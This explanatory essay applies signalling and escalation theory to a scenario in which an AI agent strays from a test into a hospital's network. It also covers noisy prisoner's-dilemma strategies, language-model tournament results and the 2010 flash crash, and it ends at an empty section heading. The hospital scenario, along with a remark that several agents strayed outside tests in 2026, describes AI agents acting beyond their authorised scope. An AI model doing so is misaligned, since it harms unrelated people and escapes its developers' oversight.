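# How misread signals escalate conflicts between AI agents, and between AI developers and governments

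## Signals, escalation and how messages are misread

A conflict can grow when one side mistakes an accident for an attack, or a sincere warning for a bluff, and responds to something the other side didn't mean. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly with nuclear war in mind. Their vocabulary applies fairly well to AI agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting through tools, such as a computer or a network), the companies that develop them, and the governments that have to interpret the agents' behaviour.

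Suppose software of unknown origin enters a hospital's network. It copies some files, tries a few hundred passwords and slows down the system that schedules operations. Investigators trace the traffic to servers in a country on bad terms with the hospital's government. That country's government may have ordered the intrusion, or a company there may have been testing an AI agent that strayed outside the test, as several did in 2026, and nobody at the company has noticed yet. The traces on the hospital's disks look much the same either way, and the hospital's government has a day or so to choose between waiting and retaliating, for example by knocking the servers offline.

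### Cheap and costly signals

In the broad sense, a signal is any message or visible act from which a receiver infers the sender's intentions or abilities, whether or not the sender intended this. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) starts with everyday examples, such as the framed degree on a doctor's wall. A patient can learn something useful from the degree, but only by interpreting it, and a fraud could hang one up too. By this definition, the hospital intrusion is a signal even if no human chose to send it.

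An ambiguous signal fits two or more intentions about equally well. A reversed signal is worse, because the receiver takes it to mean the opposite of the message sent or of the truth. This can happen when a translator drops a "not", or when the receiver sees clearly but is looking at the wrong thing. For example, if the company discovers its stray agent and immediately wipes the servers to stop the harm, the hospital's investigators might see the evidence disappear and conclude that an attacker is covering its tracks.

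The company could write to the hospital and explain, but a hostile government could get a company to write the same letter. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk because it requires no sacrifice from its sender, and a dishonest sender could send it as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is an act or message that a sender with other intentions would find too expensive or too difficult to copy.

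Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) shaped much of this literature, asked why anyone should believe a threat that the threatener would rather not carry out. He answered that the threatener has to change its own situation until carrying out the threat becomes the easier course, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, widened the question from threats to evidence in general. According to a profile in a political science journal, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals that an actor can issue "on the cheap" from what he called indices, which demand too much of the actor, or are too much a part of what it is, to be faked. ("Signal" has a narrower meaning there than the one above.) The company's apology would be a signal. Records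 of its test that an outside auditor had held since before the intrusion would be closer to an index.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided costly signals into two types. A leader sinks costs by taking on a cost up front, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by making it harmful to back down later, typically through a public commitment that voters would punish the leader for abandoning. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case, which the model leaves unexplained.

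Fearon's two types differ in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) combines these differences to get four types, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. The sender pays reducible costs now and can recover them by doing what it said it would. In the example, the company would sink a cost by paying for the hospital's repairs today, and would take on an installment cost by funding years of outside monitoring. A deposit that it gets back once it has removed the software would be a reducible cost, and a contract with a heavy penalty for lying would tie its hands.

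Quek then ran experiments on how credible people found each type. For three of the four, people found a low-cost signal no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were small. This suggests that a modest gesture may not help calm a crisis unless its cost is reducible.

Most of this theory developed around threats, where the sender wants to prove that it would fight. The company instead wants to prove that it never intended to attack, so it needs to do something that would hurt a hostile sender more than an innocent one. Opening its records to inspectors is a reasonable option, because an attacker's records would show the attack. This would also do some harm to an innocent company, because the inspectors would see its trade secrets.

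Cheap talk can still be useful. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who sees you hunting for your keys and points to the toaster, where you left them. When sender and receiver want the same thing, or expect to keep dealing with each other, the receiver can normally expect honesty. Deception can also last if an occasional deception does the receiver little harm. But the hospital's government can't assume that the two sides want the same thing, because that is what it is trying to find out.

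Adversaries can also make a message credible by taking a risk to send it. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled states whose threats are only words but may cause a breach that damages other parts of the relationship. A state that cares little about the issue has reason not to take that risk for a bluff, so a threat is some evidence that the state cares. An admission of fault arguably works in a similar way, and is more credible because a company that writes "our agent did this" invites lawsuits and lost contracts.

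### Ladders, slopes and accidents

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argues that escalation thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, so one side can cross a line it does not know about. In 1995, for example, NATO planners in Bosnia chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target purely because the missiles suited the job. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the strike as a major escalation.

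The best-known model of escalation is the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. It has 44 rungs in seven groups, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022). Kahn called the lowest three "Subcrisis Manoeuvring", which an article in Prospect magazine describes as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons.

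*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, reprints his description of the escalation ladder as a "methodological device" and his view that none of the many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war is inevitable. Kahn wrote that a typical case involves a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by trying harder if the other did not match the effort, but each holds back mostly for fear that the other will react or overreact. This restraint therefore depends on how accurately each side reads the other. Kahn also thought that de-escalating was harder than escalating, since one party can start a quarrel but it usually takes two to make an agreement.

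The RAND team objected to the ladder metaphor because "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes purpose and effort, but a conflict can intensify without anyone intending it. The team preferred to imagine people picking their way down the side of a ravine. The order of the rungs is also sometimes unclear. For example, it is hard to say whether an attempt on a leader's life is more provocative than a grave insult to the national religion.

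Deliberate escalation is a step that an actor takes knowing it will raise the stakes, such as Germany's use of unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Inadvertent escalation is an intentional act that the actor does not expect the other side to see as escalation. The Tomahawks are one example, and another is the advance of UN forces into North Korea in 1950, which brought China into the war. Beijing had tried to communicate that it would intervene, but too subtly, and it did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Even with hindsight, historians assumed for decades that China had reacted to UN troops approaching the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. Later work from Chinese records suggests that the real threshold was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

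Accidental escalation starts with an act that the side responsible did not intend, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against London and other British cities.

These cases call for different remedies. Threats may deter deliberate escalation, but they can't deter inadvertent escalation, because the actor doesn't know it is about to cross a line. It needs to learn where the other side's lines are. Governments are often reluctant to explain them, because doing so reveals what they fear. An actor prevents accidents mainly by controlling its own forces through rules, training and supervision. If an agent strays into a hospital's network while its developer thinks it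 is solving a test problem, the escalation is accidental. If a government had sent the agent to look around foreign networks, believing that nobody would mind, the escalation would be inadvertent.

How often misread signals lead to war is disputed. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a useful corrective to the idea that leaders start wars without meaning to. But it mostly doesn't address misreading, because a leader can authorise a response to an attack that never took place. Leaders can also respond deliberately to an accident, as Britain did when it raided Berlin after bombs were dropped on London by mistake.

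### When firmness helps and when it makes matters worse

To choose between a hard line and a soft one, the hospital's government needs a theory of the other side. Jervis set out two in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which lead to opposite advice.

In the deterrence model, the other side is an aggressor looking for weakness, so concessions invite further demands and firmness keeps the peace, even over small things. In the spiral model, the other side is frightened. Each party takes steps to protect itself, the other sees those steps as hostile and responds in kind, and firmness makes matters worse. One cause of the spiral, which Jervis discussed again in the journal *International Security* in the early 1980s, is that leaders on both sides assume their own peaceful intentions are clear to everyone. They conclude that the other side knows it is not threatened,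 so its preparations cannot be defensive.

Writers on the subject usually cite the summer of 1914 for the spiral model and the appeasement of Hitler for the deterrence model. Each model describes some real opponents, but deciding which one applies requires knowledge of the other side's intentions, and much of the evidence fits either. A foreign government that tightens its defences after the hospital intrusion may be guilty or innocent, because it could expect retaliation in either case.

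In Wohlstetter's extracts from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn advised against making the enemy feel any more insecure than necessary, but also against letting him feel too safe. He worried more about situations where each side could gain by striking first. Even a minor crisis or an accident might then set off what Schelling had called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side prepares to strike because it expects the other to.

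Kahn recalled that around 1960, most audiences asked about a Soviet strike that destroyed New York would have chosen some large response, without further communication with Moscow or even an investigation. By 1965, two years after the superpowers set up their hotline, he noticed that the overwhelming majority wanted the president to use it.

### What a notice is worth: a calculation

The example below uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to show how much difference a message could make to the hospital's government. Its numbers are invented.

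Suppose that before the intrusion the government puts the chance that its neighbour is hostile at 10%. A hostile neighbour would have a 50% chance of intruding like this, and a harmless one would have a 2% chance of doing so by accident. Out of 1,000 such neighbours, 100 would be hostile, and 50 of those would intrude. Of the 900 harmless ones, 18 would intrude by accident. Hostile neighbours would therefore account for 50 of the 68 intrusions, so the government should raise its estimate from 10% to about 74%.

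The next evidence is whether the government receives an incident notice, a message telling an affected party that a system has caused or may cause harm, and what the sender knows and does not know. If an accidental intruder promptly sends a notice with probability 0.8, and a hostile intruder sends a false one with probability 0.2, then on average 10 of the 50 hostile intruders and 14.4 of the 18 accidental ones send a notice. A government that receives a notice should put the probability of hostility at 10 out of 24.4, or about 41%. Without a notice, 40 hostile intruders and 3.6 accidental ones remain, so the probability is about 92%.

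In the final case, the notice carries evidence that a hostile sender could supply only 2% of the time and an accidental sender 80% of the time. That leaves 1 hostile intruder and 14.4 accidental ones, so the estimated probability of hostility falls to about 6.5%, lower than it was before the intrusion at the hospital.

| What the government has seen | Hostile cases | Accidental cases | Belief in hostility |
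|---|---|---|---|
| The intrusion alone | 50 | 18 | 74% |
| The intrusion, then silence | 40 | 3.6 | 92% |
| The intrusion, then a plain notice | 10 | 14.4 | 41% |
| The intrusion, then a notice with hard-to-fake evidence | 1 | 14.4 | 6.5% |

To decide whether to retaliate, the government has to weigh two possible mistakes. Suppose that retaliating against an innocent party does three times as much harm as failing to answer a real attack. If *p* is the probability the government assigns to hostility, retaliation looks worthwhile when *p* is greater than 3 × (1 − *p*), or above 75%. The intrusion alone leaves *p* just below that threshold. Silence raises *p* well above 75%, although the other side has done nothing further. A plain notice brings *p* down to 41%, which is enough to prevent retaliation in this example, but the government would still be very suspicious.

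The result depends heavily on the 10% starting belief that the neighbour is hostile, which is also the number officials are most likely to dispute. With everything else fixed, the intrusion alone justifies retaliation once the starting belief passes about 11%. If silence follows, about 3% is enough. After a plain notice, retaliation is justified only if the starting belief was above about 32%, and after a notice with hard-to-fake evidence, only if it was above 83%. Nobody can estimate a neighbour's hostility precisely enough to tell 10% from 12%, so two reasonable ministers could reach opposite decisions about the same intrusion.

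Silence is strong evidence of intent only if innocent parties usually speak up. An innocent company may stay silent because it has not yet noticed its agent's behaviour. If accidental intruders send a prompt notice with probability 0.3 instead of 0.8, silence raises the receiver's belief that the intrusion was deliberate to only about 76%, barely over the threshold. A receiver who wrongly assumes 0.8 will be far too confident.

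Once hostile intruders learn that sending a notice gives them more time, they will send notices too. If they do so as often as innocent parties, neither a notice nor silence will change the estimated probability that the intruder is hostile, which stays at the 74% it reached after the intrusion. Evidence that is hard to fake avoids this problem, but only until intruders learn to fake it.

The receiver's own signals can also encourage attacks. *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) analyses a game in which a defender against cyberattacks can signal its capacity to retaliate but is imperfect at attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act and whether they meant to. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender does better by sending signals that induce the attacker to attack more.

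Real receivers do not update this neatly. Under Bayes' rule, a slightly costly signal should get some weight, but for most types of cost, Quek's subjects gave it no more weight than a free one. Jervis argued that the vaguer the evidence, the more a person's existing theory shapes how they read it. An official who is already convinced that the other side is hostile may well take the notice itself for a trick. That official then counts the same suspicion twice, first as the starting point and again as a reason to dismiss the evidence against it.

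## One misread move in a repeated game

The hospital's government had one decision to make, but in most conflicts each side has to keep responding to the other's last move. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate, because either can punish a defection in the next round.

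Around 1980 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, ran a computer tournament in which strategies submitted by game theorists played this game against each other. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It also won a larger second tournament, although *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that the mix of entries had especially favoured it.

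In those tournaments, every player made the move it intended and saw the other's move correctly. In this literature, "noise" means a small chance that a player makes the opposite of its intended move, or that the other player sees the opposite of the move made. A flipped move is the simplest kind of reversed signal.

### How one error echoes

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat, and in round 2 Ann's move comes out as a defection by mistake.

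| Round | Ann | Bob | Ann's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3 Bob copies Ann's mistake while Ann copies Bob's earlier cooperation. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping each round until another error occurs. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. This is the spiral Jervis described, but without fear, because both players are only following a rule.

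A second error is equally likely to end the feud or make it worse. Say it happens in round 6, when Ann is due to defect and Bob to cooperate. If the error flips Ann's move, both cooperate and the feud ends. If it flips Bob's, both defect and keep copying each other's defection, getting 1 point each per round until a third error.

Bob copies Ann's first move, "cooperate", in round 2, Ann copies it back in round 3, and so on. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that the copied move is still "cooperate" in round 100 is about 57%, and it keeps falling towards 50%. Bob's first move starts a second chain of copies, with its own independent errors. Late in the game, each player is therefore about equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever the other does in that round. The pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 =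 2.25 points.

This result does not depend on the error rate. An error rate of one in a thousand gives the same 2.25, but takes about ten times as long to reach it. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, credit Molander with showing in 1985 that arbitrarily small error rates are enough to make cooperation between tit-for-tat players collapse.

### Three ways to stop the echo

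The most obvious remedy is to let some defections pass. A player using generous tit for tat answers cooperation with cooperation, but after a defection cooperates anyway with some probability *q*. If *q* is too high, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose. Writing T, R, P and S for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual choice is

*q* = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Each term rules out one way of cheating. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R = 2 points immediately, but loses R − S = 3 points in the next round if the other player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The player breaks even when *q* is 1/3. A player who defects in every round gets 5 points when forgiven and 1 when not. When *q* is 1/2, this averages 3 points a round, the same as the reward for cooperating. The lower of the two limits is 1/3.

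An error between two generous players has a 2/3 chance of provoking a retaliation, and each retaliation has a 2/3 chance of provoking another, so an error leads to two retaliations on average. With errors in 1% of moves, a pair of generous players averages about 2.97 points.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes the best-known evidence for generosity, an evolutionary simulation by the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund. They started with 99 randomly chosen strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, added one very close to tit for tat, and let the more successful strategies spread. The near-copy seemed to be winning for a while, but much later it declined, and generous tit for tat drove every other strategy to extinction.

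Contrite tit for tat instead has the players keep track of who is at fault. Everyone starts in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating once. The rule is to defect only when you are in good standing and the other player isn't. When Ann defects by mistake in round 2, she loses her standing. In round 3 Bob punishes her by defecting, which the rule allows, and Ann cooperates, which gets her 0 but restores her standing. In round 4 both cooperate again, so her mistake leads to exactly one retaliation.

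Under win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, a player repeats the last move if it earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0, regardless of who was at fault. Ann's mistake earns her 5 points, so she defects again, while Bob gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then earn 1 point, so they switch back to cooperating from round 4 on.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares these three remedies using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulations, in which successful rules take up a growing share of the population. The noise was random error in carrying out a choice. The tournament's entrants came from Axelrod's second round. *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (Axelrod, 1996) describes his program for rerunning that round. The program includes all 63 of the round's rules and an adjustable amount of noise.

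Wu and Axelrod found that generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When the others had adapted, contrition was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They also found that Pavlov was not robust.

That last result is in tension with two papers from 1993. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund ran evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection, and Pavlov unexpectedly did better than tit for tat. In *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, Kraines and Kraines found that mutual cooperation evolves between Pavlov and a wide variety of opponents.

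The difference probably comes from the opponents Pavlov faced. Against a player that always defects, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting, scoring 0 and 1 in turn, while the defector scores 5 and 1. A fixed field of entries may contain many such defectors, but an evolving population can eliminate them, and then Pavlov's main weakness hardly matters.

### When both players believe themselves innocent

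So far, Ann's move has actually gone wrong, and both players can see that. Now suppose Ann cooperates in round 2 as she intended, but Bob sees a defection.

If they are playing contrite tit for tat, Bob concludes that Ann has lost her good standing, and he punishes her in round 3. Ann knows that she cooperated, so she sees this as an unprovoked attack and punishes Bob in round 4. But Bob thought his own defection was fair, and when Ann cooperated in round 3 he considered the matter closed. Her punishment therefore looks unprovoked to him, and he punishes her in round 5. Although the rule they are following is designed for reconciliation, they alternate just as two tit-for-tat players would, because neither believes they have done anything wrong.

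The table below compares the rules when both players use the same one. The averages follow from the payoffs and a 1% error rate.

| Rule | After one mistaken act | After one misperceived act | Average per round with 1% mistaken acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Alternating retaliation | Alternating retaliation | 2.25 |
| Generous tit for tat | Two retaliations on average | Two retaliations on average | 2.97 |
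| Contrite tit for tat | One retaliation | Alternating retaliation | 2.98 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | One lone defection, then one round of mutual defection | 2.95 |

Contrition does slightly better than the other three strategies when a player makes the wrong move by mistake, but no better than plain tit for tat when a player misreads the other's move. Generosity works against both kinds of error because a generous player does not need to know who is at fault.

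In practice, a mistaken act can turn into a mistaken perception. Until the company notices that its AI agent strayed into the hospital's network, it will believe itself innocent and see any retaliation as an attack. Contrition requires the offender to know about the offence and both sides to share a record of what happened. Logs held by an outside auditor could supply that record, which would let the company use the contrite rule instead of relying on the hospital's generosity.

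### Whether forgiveness invites exploitation

The standard objection to generosity is that an opponent who knows about it will defect on purpose and blame the noise. The formula for *q* only partly answers this. At 1/3, a deliberate defection passed off as an accident gains nothing on average, but it loses nothing either. The safe level of forgiveness is also sensitive to the payoffs. If the temptation to defect rises from 5 points to 5.5, the limit falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

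The formula also applies only to very long games. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the limit falls to about 0.26, because the game may end before any retaliation. With a 25% chance, the limit is about 0.11. With a 75% chance, even a player who never forgives cannot deter a defection, because the expected punishment is at most 0.75 points and the gain is 2.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studied a version of the game in which players take turns. Noise made forgiveness essential, but opponents could exploit it if cooperation was not valuable enough, and it failed in a population that exploiters already dominated. Although noise makes forgiveness more useful, it does not necessarily make it more likely to evolve. In *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, Ioannou (2013) simulated the evolution of simple programs subject to errors of both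 action and perception. As errors became more frequent, the programs that prevailed tended to cooperate less and tolerate fewer defections.

Contrition avoids much of the problem. A contrite player accepts punishment only for their own offences and retaliates for everyone else's, so a habitual defector does not go unpunished.

Another response is to judge from the evidence whether each defection was intended. Mahadew and Shock built agents, which are not language models, that use Bayes' rule to estimate an opponent's hidden intention from the moves they see. If errors happen 5% of the time, an agent that sees a single defection should attribute it to noise only if it was already more than 95% sure that its opponent meant to cooperate.

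Mahadew and Shock compared these agents with simpler ones that take every move at face value, over 5,000 rounds and at noise levels from 0 to 25%. When two agents of the same kind played each other at 5% noise, the ones that inferred intentions cooperated more. At about 10%, that advantage was gone. Between 10% and 15%, cooperation between the intention-inferring agents collapsed, with both cooperating in only a quarter of rounds, while cooperation between the simpler agents declined gradually. When one agent defected by accident, the other retaliated, which made the first more suspicious and led to further retaliation. Mahadew and Shock saw no such collapse when the intention-inferring agents played against plain tit for tat, whose strategy never changes.

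Trying to understand the other side's intentions is therefore not always safer than following a fixed rule, at least when both sides are trying to understand each other and errors are common. The agents learned to defect constantly against win-stay, lose-shift. Their score alternated between 5 points and 1, which averages 3, the same as cooperating.

### Language models in the game

The largest published test with language models is probably Payne and Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). They entered models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic into seven evolutionary tournaments with the payoffs above, mostly alongside ten classic strategies. Each model received the rules, the match history and the chance that the game would end after each round, and had to explain its reasoning before choosing a move. The tournaments produced nearly 32,000 decisions.

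Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round. These rates give a rough idea of how a pair would recover from an accidental defection. The two return to mutual cooperation in the next round only if the player who defected cooperates again and the other player cooperates despite the defection. The last column below is the product of the rates for these two choices, taken from the tournament that pitted the three companies' models against each other.

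| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after exploiting | Both cooperate in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| Generous tit for tat (*q* = 1/3) | 33% | 100% | 33% |

The estimate is crude because it assumes that a model would react to a slip as it does to any other defection, and because the models are now old. Still, it shows how much the choice of model could matter.

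The same results bear on the objection about exploitation. This tournament had a 10% chance of ending after each round, so the safe level of forgiveness was about 26%. Claude and GPT-4o mini forgave much more than that, and Gemini much less. Gemini grew from four agents to six and Claude from four to five, while OpenAI fell to three. In a harsher tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves and was extinct by the third of five phases, while Gemini cooperated in 2% and took over most of the population.

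When one tournament reintroduced a player that moved at random, both models cooperated more often after being exploited. The rate rose from 16% to 23% for GPT-4o mini and from 3% to 11% for Gemini. But a random player isn't trying to cooperate, so forgiving its defections is different from forgiving a cooperative partner's mistake.

Singh (2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* and found that the models did about as well as the best of those strategies. When an opponent switched strategy, the models responded within a few rounds. This helps if the switch is real, but in a noisy game they could also react too quickly to an accident.

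Language models may add noise of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matched models' moves in each game to the standard strategy they most resembled, and found that the models departed from it in about 7% to 21% of rounds. Some departures may have been deliberate, but an opponent would struggle to tell them from errors. The upper part of that range is above the noise level at which Mahadew and Shock's agents stopped cooperating.

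The software around a model can add errors too. In an experiment in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), if the program cannot interpret a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection, so the opponent sees a hostile move that the model did not choose.

Tests that deliberately flip moves are still rare. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026) uses flipped moves as one of five sources of stress in a simulated population. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) adds accidents that only the affected side knows about, but its setting is a simulated nuclear crisis.

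*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) is the most detailed test in the prisoner's dilemma itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three prompt styles, then turned them into code. The programs played 1,000-round matches, with or without a 10% chance of each move flipping. In populations of 12, higher-scoring types replaced the others until one type remained. Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this process 500 times per condition.

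When runs started with equal numbers of each type of agent, noise made them end with only aggressive agents more often for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With the simplest prompt, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 2% to 24% for Claude and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When 8 of the 12 agents were aggressive at the start, 52% to 77% of runs with noise ended this way, compared with 12% to 65% of runs without it.

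Zúñiga Bolívar also compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with published results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, noise reduced cooperative endings by 6 percentage points for the newer model and 13 for the older one, but the difference was not statistically significant. He tested only one set of strategies per model and prompt, and the strategies ran as fixed code, so no model had to judge whether an unexpected defection was deliberate.

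## Trading programs in the flash crash of May 2010

Fixed code that cannot judge anyone's intentions also trades in real markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in under five minutes, to 9–10% below their opening level, and recovered most of that fall within about 15 minutes. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin point out in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that no news about companies or the economy could explain such a brief collapse. The crash is probably the best-documented case of automated systems driving each other towards a result that hardly any of their owners wanted.

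Most studies place the centre of the crash in the E-mini, a futures contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, so investors use it to bet on the whole market or insure against a fall. The exchange's computers keep an order book, which lists standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A market is liquid when the book holds enough offers to absorb a large trade without much change in price.

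### How the selling fed on itself

At 2:32 pm in New York, with the market already falling, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Aldrich and colleagues identify the company as Waddell & Reed. Staff at the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It describes a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time".

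The rule limits a seller to a small share of trading volume, which should keep it from swamping the market. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, defended the orders as designed to adapt to liquidity. But volume can rise without any new buyers entering the market. If two dealers sell one contract back and forth ten times, volume rises by ten.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses the exchange's trading records to identify 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell huge numbers of contracts but hold few for long. Together these accounts rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order to sell 75,000. They bought about 3,000 in the first ten minutes, and then some began selling aggressively, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while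 their combined position changed by only about 200.

Under the fund's rule, 27,000 contracts of volume called for selling about 2,400 more. The volume figure was correct, and the rule used it to measure how much selling the market could absorb. But much of the volume came from traders getting rid of contracts they had just bought, so high volume had become a sign that the market could absorb less.

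A simplified calculation shows how sensitive the rule is to this. Suppose other business produces 10,000 contracts of volume a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times before reaching someone who keeps it. If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × *s*) in the next. Sales settle at about 990 a minute when *k* is 1, about 1,640 when *k* is 5, and 9,000 when *k* is 10. When *k* is 12, each extra contract sold leads to more than one extra sale a minute later, so sales keep growing until the order is complete or something interrupts trading.

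| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The fund's program starts selling |
| About 2:42 | The steepest part of the fall begins |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056, down 5.1% since 2:32, and the exchange's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading reopens at 1,056.75 |
| About 2:48 | The E-mini reaches 1,097, while shares in the consulting firm Accenture sell for one cent |
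| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

Falling prices also triggered sales directly through stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), given to a Senate subcommittee by CME's chairman, describes the last second before the pause. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25, which triggered more stop orders down to 1,059, where another order for 150 took it to 1,056. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the exchange's chief executive, says this final six-point drop took five milliseconds. By then, buy orders in the order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day.

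### Disputes about the cause

CME Group objected to the official account the day after it came out. The fund's order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and other traders did not know how large the order was. In the steepest three and a half minutes, the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales. It did more than half of its selling while prices were rising.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The program based its sales on the previous minute's volume, so its share would drop to 4.5% whenever volume doubled from one minute to the next, even if it followed its rule exactly. The figure also compares the fund's sales with a total that high-frequency traders had inflated by trading with each other, which repeats the confusion between volume and liquidity. Kirilenko and colleagues separately counted the trades of accounts that ended the day as clear net sellers. During the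 13-minute fall, these accounts sold about 83,600 more contracts than they bought, while the fund's program sold about 35,000, roughly two-fifths as many.

A better objection is that prices rose while the program was selling faster. After the pause, it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about seven minutes, roughly twice as fast as before. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash. The main difference was in the buying. During the fall, accounts that ended the day as clear net buyers bought only about 49,700 contracts, and opportunistic traders bought much of the rest at ever lower prices. During the recovery, these net buyers bought about 110,400, almost exactly what the net sellers were selling.

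Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders' programs often take the last few offers at a price just before it moves, then post new offers at the next price. On the three previous days, they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a standing offer, but 58% of those that took the last 100 contracts before a price rise. On a calm day, this costs slower traders a little money. In a falling market, it uses up the remaining offers to buy and speeds up the fall. The version published in a finance journal (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. If so, behaviour that had looked harmless all week became dangerous because market conditions changed.

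The regulators' report drew on an early version of this study, so the study does not independently support it. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and because the data are confidential, they doubted that other researchers would ever be able to check the results. Aldrich and colleagues offer a partial check using order-book data bought from the exchange, and they also found the official explanation consistent with the evidence. In their simulation, a large sell order could cause a flash crash without any news, and the risk depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who traded on what they thought shares were worth.

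### The Sarao case

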